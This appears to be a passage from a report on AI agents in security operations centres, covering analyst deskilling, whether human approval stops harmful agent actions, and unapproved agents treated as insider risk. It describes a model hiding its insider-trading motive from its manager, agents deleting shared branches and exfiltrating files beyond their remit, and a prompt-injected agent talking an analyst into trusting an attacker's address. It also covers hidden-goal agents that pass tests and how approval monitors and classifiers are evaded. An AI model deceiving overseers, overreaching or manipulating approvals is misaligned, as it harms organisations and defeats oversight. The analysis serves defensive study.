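To check an agent's report, an analyst also has to know what a wrong one looks like. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can destroy this kind of knowledge.

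1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People are left with the rest, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. The remaining tasks are difficult. A person usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.
3. People acquire that skill, and keep it, by using it often and seeing the results.
4. Automation takes away the routine work in which they used it.

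Automation therefore weakens the skill it depends on. A more reliable system weakens it more, because people have fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience.

The first two premises are plausible for a SOC. An agent handles the familiar alerts and passes on the ones it can't settle, which tend to need local knowledge, as the tunnel alerts did. The South Florida analysts had worked in the SOC for at least six months, mostly without the agent, before they used it on live tickets. They had learned what was normal on campus by triaging alerts, and they used that knowledge to correct the agent. A student who joined the following year and used the agent from the first shift might not have that knowledge.

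Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the agent's design. An agent that only copies addresses between systems takes away little work worth practising. If it also writes the verdict, the analyst no longer has to make the judgement, or at least doesn't have to form one before reading the agent's. This distinction is less clear in practice, because an analyst who looks up a hundred machines by hand also learns which departments own them and what the machines usually do.

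The third premise is a factual claim about learning, and it needs testing more than the others. Much triage consists of closing the same false alarm again and again, and analysts may learn very little from it after many repetitions. If so, junior analysts could stop doing a large part of their routine work without losing much skill.

### What happens to people who learn or work with AI

The closest recent evidence comes from an experiment with software developers rather than security analysts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group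 finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task scored below 40% on average, while those who asked for explanations or worked to understand the generated code scored 65% or more. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more likely to ask questions. The experiment also covered only one session, so it cannot show what happens over a year on the job.

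*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in mathematics with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for the exam, they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had one. A second version gave hints that teachers had prepared and avoided giving the answer. Pupils with this version scored 127% better on practice problems than pupils without a chatbot, and about the same in the exam.

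These two experiments concern people who are still learning. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines people who already have a skill, in this case doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious tissue on the screen during an examination of the bowel. The study compared only examinations done without the software, from before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational and had no control group, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall.

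These results support Bainbridge's third premise fairly well for learners and more weakly for experienced staff. The studies covered programmers, pupils and doctors but not triage, so they can't settle how much skill junior analysts would lose if an agent took over their routine work. Programmers get quick feedback because a program either runs or fails, but an analyst who wrongly closes a ticket may never hear about it. Junior analysts might therefore learn less from routine work than programmers do, and so lose less when an agent takes it over. Or they might lose more, if they depend more on the checks and conversations that go with each ticket.

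Most of the evidence from SOCs is about what people expect to happen. One analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compared language models to navigation software and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. The analyst feared a generation that relies completely on the models and a SOC that can no longer work without them. Other interviewees thought that less expert analysts trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. This conflicts with the view that the models help junior staff most.

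The South Florida study doesn't provide much evidence about newcomers either, because the researchers offered the agent only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. This was a sensible precaution against missed errors, but it meant that nobody observed the people who had the most to gain or lose as learners.

### Can the agent do the teaching?

An obvious reply to Bainbridge is that a language model can explain itself, unlike a machine in an industrial plant. Some employers already use language models to train staff. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the security chief of a large company described a system that trains new analysts, particularly at an office in India with high staff turnover. It writes exercises by topic and skill level, so analysts can't memorise last year's questions, and the chief reported that onboarding had become much faster. An engineer elsewhere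 said that juniors could put their questions to a searchable knowledge base, which left senior staff more time for important work. Both accounts are impressions from managers or colleagues, and faster onboarding doesn't necessarily produce better analysts. But the Turkish experiment does show that an AI tool designed to teach can avoid the harm caused by one that gives answers.

An agent designed to close tickets won't necessarily teach the analysts who use it. In the South Florida study, analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets, and they asked it to explain its method or source only once. In most of the other tickets, they waited for the report and then either used it or did not. These analysts already knew the work and had little reason to ask for explanations. But a newcomer with a queue of tickets would be under at least as much pressure to accept the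 report and move on.

Agents can also free time for harder cases. One of the South Florida analysts valued the agent less for its speed than for removing "the boring procedural tasks" and leaving more time to study the ticket in depth. If juniors spend the saved hours investigating real incidents with a senior colleague, they could be better trained than people who spent the same year dismissing false alarms. But a manager who sees tickets close in half the time may assign twice as many, and the analyst would then lose the practice that routine work provided without gaining any on harder cases.

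A SOC can reduce the risk by having junior analysts record their own verdict and reasons on a share of their tickets before they see the agent's. They would then compare the two and discuss any differences with a senior analyst. In the 02:10 case, a newcomer who has already decided to check the mailbox will notice if the agent's report leaves it out. The employer gives up some of the time saved on those tickets, but it gets verdicts that the agent has not influenced, which it can use to measure both the agent and the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

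## Approval: whether a person in the loop stops harmful actions

An analyst who files a wrong report can reopen the ticket the next day, but an approved action takes effect at once. In the 02:10 case, an agent with write access might ask the analyst to approve locking the accounting employee's account. It might also ask to delete the rule that forwards the employee's mail, which would remove evidence against the thief. The argument that asking for approval prevents harm has five premises.

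1. The agent puts the harmful action to a person before carrying it out.
2. The person has time to consider it.
3. The person can see what the action will do.
4. The person can tell that it would be harmful.
5. The person is free to refuse.

If any of these five conditions is false, the action may go ahead. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, approval would stop only 59% of harmful actions (0.9⁵).

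There is little evidence from SOCs on whether human approval stops harmful actions. Palmieri and colleagues found that research on AI in cyber investigations has concentrated on collecting and analysing information and neglected verification and decision support. The best experiments instead involve programmers, employees of a technology company, and volunteers on mock websites.

### Actions that never reach a person

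People often switch approval requests off. By default, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval altogether.

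These are programmers who choose their own settings. A SOC can take that choice away from its analysts, but the administrator who sets the rules may face the same temptation when tickets pile up.

An agent may also fail to ask because the harmful step looks routine. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) reports this as one of the main weaknesses of six agents tested on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Two agents noted in their reasoning that the box was ticked but left it alone because unticking it wasn't part of the task. Only OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, both designed to operate a computer, stopped to ask the user about such steps.

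### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the 93% figure as an admission that the person in the loop is not a meaningful control.

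As with accepted reports, the rate alone doesn't prove that, since most requests are probably harmless. A more revealing figure is that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed before starting work. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the difference suggests that users think harder about one substantial question than about a stream of small ones.

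Anthropic also tested directly whether people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

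This fall is good evidence of fatigue, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the failure, and an employer is unlikely to fix the rest just by sending fewer requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An analyst who would have to explain a payroll outage might read the requests more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was preparing to replace most of these requests with auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but the test counted only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%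 of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible only if they review those changes much better than the testers did.

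### What the reviewer can see

An approval request is useful only if the reviewer can see what the agent did and what it will do next. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

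In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the basket in the browser contained only two.

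The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The steps were sensible, but the agent had carried one of them out badly.

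Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked the checklist to the full record and tested it on 12 new people. Each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

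Accuracy rose by two judgements out of 48 because participants rejected fewer correct answers with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers whichever display they used. The new display also made participants faster, and more confident when they were wrong.

An agent's request to lock an account could mislead an analyst in the same way. The request might list a login search, a threat-intelligence lookup and a calendar check, the steps any analyst would take, even though the login search covered the wrong employee. The studies can't show how often this would happen, because they were small and most of the tasks involved answering questions from the web. Participants in the third study also had about five minutes per answer and could search for themselves, which is more than many approval requests allow.

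### Recognising the harm

A reviewer may see everything relevant and still not recognise the problem. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Many said they checked only whether the final result worked, and some did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong. The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious flaw that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a silent flaw that the tests did not catch in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

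Participants readily spotted the obvious flaws, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 silent flaws (39%) for which the researchers had usable results. Most participants did make some further check.

| Stage reached | Silent flaws, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the flaw | 35 |
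| Participant recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Participant corrected it | 26 |

Two more participants found and fixed the flaw by reading the code. Someone approving an action only needs to recognise a problem, not fix it, and participants recognised the problem 32 times out of 71 (45%).

The largest loss came from checks that could not have revealed the flaw. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Security analysts could make a similar mistake by looking up an internet address again when the evidence of theft is in the mailbox.

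Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a flaw. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent flaw survived, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill was a better indicator. Beginners corrected 17% of silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

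A recent failure may make people more attentive, but probably not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after seeing an obvious flaw than before. If the effect is real, it is a problem for a SOC, where an analyst might approve dozens of sound requests between two bad ones.

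The experiment concerned finished code, not requests for permission to act. Participants corrected 8% of the flaws in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more when it mattered. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a flaw, and harmful requests should be much rarer in a SOC, which gives analysts less reason to stay alert.

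### Free to refuse

In the second part of their study, Tang and colleagues had 22 people do eight tasks alone on the manipulative websites and supervise Operator on eight others. When supervising, participants watched a recording of the agent at work and could approve its actions by letting the recording play or object by skipping the task.

Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone did on ten of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 because they count the four ties. This is the most encouraging result for human supervision in the three experiments, but the details are less so. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A person's decision matters most on those five, where the supervised avoidance rates were as follows.

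| Design | Avoided under supervision |
|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 82% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 80% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 33% |
| Account registration that looks compulsory | 25% |

Each figure is based on about 11 people. Supervisors also reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than people working alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. An analyst who reviews an agent's request to lock one account could similarly overlook a second account that the thief has taken over, because it isn't in the request.

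Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They could refuse without consequence, since nobody needed the shopping. An analyst who refuses to lock an account may leave an attacker with access to it, and one who refuses to close tickets may have to explain a growing backlog to a manager. None of the three experiments put people under that kind of pressure, so the premise that a reviewer is free to refuse remains untested.

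Being free to reject an agent's action also doesn't ensure that a person will stop a harmful one. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Other participants wanted a third choice besides accepting and rejecting. With that choice, the analyst handling the 02:10 login might end the foreign session but leave the account open, which is easier to justify at night than doing nothing or locking out a colleague who may be travelling.

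### A queue of 200 requests

Reviewing fewer requests can stop more harmful actions. Suppose a SOC's agents make 200 requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. An analyst who reviews all 200 and catches 60% of the harmful ones lets through an average of 0.8 a day. Suppose instead that software selects 20 high-stakes requests for her to review and allows the rest automatically. If those 20 include an average of 1.8 of the day's two harmful requests and she catches 90% of those, she misses 0.18. The software allows another 0.2 without review, so about 0.4 harmful actions go ahead each day, half as many as before.

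The main reason to expect better reviews from fewer requests is that the reviewer has more time for each one. In an eight-hour shift with no other work, 200 requests leave 2.4 minutes each, while 20 leave 24 minutes. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was spent on the repair, so more time won't necessarily produce better decisions.

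The benefit depends on two assumptions, and it disappears if either is too optimistic.

| | Harmful requests reviewed | Share caught | Harmful actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 2.0 | 60% | 0.80 |
| Review 20, as assumed | 1.8 | 90% | 0.38 |
| Review 20, but the selection is poor | 1.2 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Review 20, but attention doesn't improve | 1.8 | 60% | 0.92 |

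Selective review is better when the share of harmful requests it selects, multiplied by the share of those that the analyst catches, exceeds 60%. In the original example, the product is 81%. If she catches 90% of the harmful requests she reviews, the software has to select more than two-thirds of all harmful requests. An attacker who knows the selection rule can make that difficult, for instance by splitting one large data transfer into many small ones.

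The example also counts all harmful actions as equally serious and leaves out the downside of refusing harmless ones. If the requests that skip review are low-stakes, selective review can reduce the total damage even when the number of harmful actions that go ahead rises slightly.

The catch rates of 60% and 90% are invented. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, reviewing every action would let 1.73 harmful actions through per day. Reviewing only 20 actions at the early-session catch rate of 17% would let through 1.69, almost as many. A shorter queue helps only if reviewers can also see what an action will do and recognise the harm.

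### When the explanation is part of the attack

An agent may also persuade the person reviewing its actions to approve a harmful one. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of security risks many companies use as a baseline, published ten risks for AI agents. The ninth is human-agent trust exploitation, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines as abusing people's trust and their deference to authority to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes confident, polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions.

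Suppose the thief in the 02:10 case has planted text that takes control of the triage agent. The agent reports that the calendar confirms the trip and that the forwarding rule belongs to an approved archiving project. It then asks the analyst to add the foreign address to the trusted list. If she approves, the thief's next login won't produce an alert.

An agent that had misread the evidence could make the same request as a compromised one, and the analyst might be unable to tell which it was. But the two cases call for different defences. A mistaken agent's report often still contains evidence that contradicts its conclusion, whereas a compromised agent can omit that evidence or explain it away in advance. Asking for a fuller explanation may therefore expose a mistake, but it gives a compromised agent another chance to persuade the analyst.

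Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic says an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the company included this text, the classifier performed worse on its test of overreach. But without it, if a command names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Analysts need that context, but they could read the proposed action and the source evidence before the agent's argument for the action.

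It isn't clear how often attackers use this method. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name real incidents for several of the ten risks, including EchoLeak, but none for this one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* mentions invoice fraud through an AI assistant as a case from production, but the company sells protection for agents. The experiments do show that deception needn't be sophisticated to work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted nearly half the wrong answers from an agent that wasn't trying to deceive them.

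Approval also comes late in such an attack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes a chain that starts when someone hijacks the agent's goal, continues through misused tools and spreading failures, and ends with a person trusting the agent too much. If the triage agent had no permission to change the trusted list, the analyst's judgement would not be the last defence.

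### Designing a better request

Each of the usual remedies repairs a different part of the argument for approval.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-chosen requests | The reviewer has time | Harmful actions outside the selection go ahead |
| A delay before the action | The reviewer has time | A thief keeps access in the meantime |
| A preview of effects | The reviewer can see what the action will do | Some effects are hard to predict |
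| Evidence from the source system | The reviewer can recognise the harm | An attacker may have planted false evidence there |
| A second reviewer | The reviewer can recognise the harm and may find it easier to refuse | Both may make the same mistake |
| An undo | Nothing, but it limits the damage when approval fails | It can't recall data that has left the company |

None of them ensures that the agent asks for approval. That requires the system that carries out the action to reject it unless a person has approved it.

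A preview and source evidence should come first, because the biggest failures in the experiments were in seeing and recognising harm. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. An approval request that repeated the user's phrase would have looked harmless, but a list of the shared branches would have given the user a reason to refuse. For an account lock, the preview could show which sessions will end and whether a payment run depends on the account.

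Software should take the information for the preview directly from the server or the mail system, because a compromised agent can falsify a preview it writes itself. Screenshots of source pages, like those the South Florida agent supplied, would also be useful. Tang and colleagues also want each request to show what the agent inspected, which alternatives it considered and what warning signs it found or ignored.

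The material in an approval request can create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on their checklist contributed to this, because the software ticked a requirement whenever the agent recorded having met it. A safer request would tick only the requirements that software has independently confirmed. It would also list the agent's assumptions, which participants in the study found useful, and mark anything the agent looked for and couldn't find.

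Delays suit actions that are hard to reverse and can wait, such as deleting a mailbox, but they are a poor choice for urgent ones, such as locking out a thief. An undo suits urgent actions that are easy to reverse. An analyst can restore a wrongly locked account in minutes but cannot retrieve an email sent to an outsider. An undo also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

A second reviewer catches less than expected if both reviewers tend to miss the same harmful requests. If two people each caught 60% of harmful requests independently, only 16% would get past both (0.4 × 0.4). Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers' errors overlap. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A second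 analyst is more useful if they check different evidence, for example by phoning the employee while the first analyst reads the logs.

Employers can use test requests for approvals as well as test alerts. As in Anthropic's experiment, they can occasionally replace a harmless request with a dangerous one that cannot run, and then tell the analyst the result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants corrected 28% of silent flaws in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. They did not check more often, but they aimed their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed, so an employer shouldn't rely on asking analysts how sure they are. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when each person's ratings were compared across tasks. A request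 form could ask analysts to name the evidence they looked at.

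## Insider risk: unapproved agents and the monitoring of staff

An approval process protects a company only from the AI agents it knows about. If an employee connects an agent to her work account without telling anyone, nobody in the SOC sets its permissions or reviews its requests. Security teams treat unapproved agents as an insider risk and look for them partly by monitoring employees.

The UK's authority on personnel security, NPSA, defines insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm "because of the action or inaction of an insider". An insider is anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Until 2023, NPSA counted people as insiders only if they exploited their access or intended to. It widened the definition because its research indicated that people who mean no harm also cause losses. The US government's definition, in CISA's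 *Defining Insider Threats*, also covers accidents, such as sending a business document to a mistyped email address.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) object that "literally everyone" is an insider under NPSA's new definition. They reserve the term "insider" for people who betray an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. NPSA's wider definition is more useful for assessing the risk from AI agents, because an employee who connects an agent is usually just trying to get her work done.

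### Is an agent an insider?

Official definitions of an insider cover only people, so they exclude AI agents. Martin and Mercer would replace "person" with "entity", a change they had already suggested in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. The security vendor Proofpoint proposes counting any "human or non-human actor" with trusted access. CISA has not made a similar change. Its insider threat guide, revised in September 2026, covers AI that deceives employees but leaves out the risk from a company's own agents, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

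An agent has the access and knowledge of an insider. A triage agent that can search every mailbox has more access than most employees, and its standing instructions may describe which alerts the company ignores. But the usual pre-employment checks don't apply, because an agent has no debts or criminal record. Martin and Mercer suggest instead testing the model's honesty and reviewing its model card, a document describing its purpose and test results. They compare the card to a CV and warn that vendors will describe their products favorably.

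An agent's motive is harder to determine. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer cite, a language model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip and traded on it, although its instructions suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Martin and Mercer don't interpret this as deliberate deceit. The model's stated goal was to make money, and they argue that while an employee would know she could be fired for ignoring management, a language model may miss this.

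*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which training leaves an agent with subtly wrong goals. The agent would pass every test and cause harm only in real use. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true by definition, because the survey assumes that the agent behaves well whenever anyone tests it. The argument doesn't show how many company agents are like this, if any. Agents can also do damage without having wrong goals. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy, with no human intent involved. This explanation fits the overreach cases better.

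Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the AI equivalent of disciplinary action. Decommissioning stops the agent concerned but has no effect on how other agents behave, whereas disciplining an employee also warns her colleagues. An employer can therefore treat agents as insiders when setting access and monitoring activity, but cannot rely on deterrence to control them.

### "Digital employee" or software?

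Some companies now manage agents as "digital employees". The bank BNY launched its first in 2025, and its chief information officer told Fortune (2026) that the bank onboards and continuously monitors them while accountability "always remains with our people". The main argument for this approach is administrative. McNeely, whose company Delinea sells identity security, points out in *How to manage the employees that don't clock in* that when a company hires someone, it creates an account, assigns access and records a manager, whereas an agent often arrives with none of these. Workday's *Should CIOs Treat AI Agents as Apps or Digital Employees?* also favours the employee model and describes the role of human resources as critical. Workday sells human resources software.

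The case for treating agents as software is that calling them "employees" changes how people supervise them. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers, who identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. According to GRC Report, the employee label also increased unnecessary escalation and didn't improve adoption.

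| Decision | Agent as digital employee | Agent as software |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | Human resources or the team that uses it | IT |
| Before it starts | Someone defines its role, access and manager | Engineers test the version they will install |
| After an error | Its manager reviews its performance and narrows its role | Engineers repair the fault and repeat the tests |
| When the vendor changes the model | Nothing, since the "employee" is the same | Engineers test it again |
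| When it is no longer needed | It goes through an exit process | IT uninstalls it and cancels its credentials |

Employers can manage an agent partly like an employee, with its own account, a named owner and an exit process, and partly like software, with testing and repair. Retesting matters because, as Martin and Mercer note, an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original installation. The study is a reason to avoid giving agents human names and job titles, as some employers now do according to National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace*, but not a reason to avoid giving them their own accounts. The World Economic Forum's playbook for agents, quoted in The Sociable's *Onboarding AI agents Can Be Like Onboarding New Employees*, makes the same distinction and calls its comparison with employees "structural" only.

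### How an unapproved agent gets in

None of this helps with an agent that nobody registered. For example, the accounting employee's invoice assistant might be a personal one she already uses at home.

1. She connects it to her work mail by clicking "allow". The mail system gives the assistant a token, and she installs nothing on her company laptop.
2. The suppliers' payment portal offers no such connection, so she gives the assistant her password.
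3. In spring she stops using it. She doesn't cancel the token or change the password, so the assistant can still get in.

Her employer may see very little of this. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) explains that the data passes directly between the two cloud services, so it never crosses the company's network, where leak-prevention software would inspect it.

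Pasting text into a chatbot carries a different risk from connecting an assistant to a mailbox. SecureWorld mentions that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules. The upload exposed those documents but didn't let ChatGPT fetch others. The accounting employee's assistant can read mail that arrives months after she connected it, including messages she never opens. Telling staff not to paste confidential text would protect the documents, but it wouldn't stop her from giving an assistant access to her mail.

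Attackers can also steal access that an employee leaves open. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had granted to the AI chat tool Drift and used them to take data from hundreds of firms' Salesforce systems. Drift's customers had connected it for ordinary business reasons, and the tokens worked for anyone who held them.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports a case in which an employee gave an agent their login to gather research data. The agent went through the company's entire OneDrive, a file-storage service, and copied it to an outside cloud account. The employee later left, but IT never disabled their account and the agent kept running. The security team noticed only because of the number of automated requests and the amount of AI processing. The story comes from Rob Juncker, an executive at the security company Mimecast, who didn't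 name the employer, so nobody can check the details. Still, it exposes a gap in Martin and Mercer's list of safeguards, which has exit procedures for people but none for AI. They doubt that an AI system could go on causing harm once a company removes it, but in Juncker's account the company didn't remove the agent when the employee left.

### The Dashlane and KnowBe4 surveys

In November 2026, Dashlane, which sells credential security, published a survey of 3,800 people in the UK, the US and France, including 1,000 UK workers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 19% of the UK workers had shared a password or other login credential with an AI tool or agent, and 48% had let AI do at least one activity, such as opening email, company files or customer information, without first seeking permission. TechRadar's *'The risks of AI spread faster'* adds that one in ten let AI process payments, and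 that 42% had never received guidance on what is safe to share.

The 19% doesn't measure how many people gave an agent working access, because it would also include anyone who pasted a password into a chatbot while asking for help. The 48% could mean either that workers didn't ask their employer or that they let the AI act without requiring their own approval, which is a separate problem.

In response to another question in the survey, 15% of workers said they had given an AI tool access to something and later discovered that it shouldn't have had that access. Of these, 45% said the access was still active, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or 43% according to TechRadar. So between 64 and 68 of the 1,000 workers knew about the problem and had left it in place.

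*From Agentic Risk to Human Wins* (2026), a report by the security training company KnowBe4, surveyed 800 security leaders and 3,200 employees at organisations with at least 250 staff. Of the leaders whose organisations use AI, 58% said AI tools or agents were already acting autonomously in multiple workflows. That figure includes the 17% of leaders who said this happened with limited human oversight. Among employees who use AI at work, 27% occasionally used tools they had found themselves, and another 10% mainly used such tools.

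KnowBe4 describes this result as over a third of employees "commonly" sourcing their own agentic AI tools where official ones are unavailable or restrictive. But most of that third answered "occasionally", and the question was about AI tools in general and did not cover reasons. Employers may also allow some of the tools that employees find themselves.

Other surveys included similar questions. Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls* (2025) covers an earlier 1Password survey, Neon Cyber's *Concern to Control* cites the security company's own research, and Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports a survey by the automation company Zapier.

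| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashlane | UK workers | Use AI tools their employer doesn't know about | 25% |
| Zapier | Workers at US companies with 500 or more staff | Used a personal device or account to reach an AI tool their employer restricts | 26% |
| 1Password, 2025 | Employees | Have used AI tools their company hadn't approved | 27% |
| KnowBe4 | Employees who use AI at work | Use tools they found themselves, at least occasionally | 37% |
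| Neon Cyber | Knowledge workers | Knowingly used AI tools their company hadn't approved | 39.6% |

In all these results, a sizeable minority of staff use AI their employer hasn't supplied or approved. None of the results measures how many of those tools are agents with access to company accounts. Zapier's figure for sharing credentials is 31% and Dashlane's is 19%, but the two surveys differ in country, company size and wording.

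"Incident" is an even looser term. In Dashlane's survey, 72% of UK security executives reported an incident involving an AI agent's credentials or access in the past year. In 1Password's 2026 survey, which Help Net Security covered, 33% of developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too much access. Nearly three-quarters of developers reported some unintended consequence from agents, but that included inaccurate output. NPSA's definition of an insider event includes any activity that could result in harm, so almost every company has such events. A count of incidents is of little use unless we also know whether anyone lost data or money.

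Executives and employees also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. In Dashlane's survey, 92% of executives were confident that they knew about every AI agent in their organisation, while a quarter of workers said they used AI tools their employer didn't know about. The questions differ, because some AI tools, such as chatbots, may not be agents, and the two groups may work for different companies. Still, if a quarter of workers everywhere used an unknown tool, the chance that a company of 20 people had none would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The executives' confidence would be justified only if these unknown tools were almost never agents.

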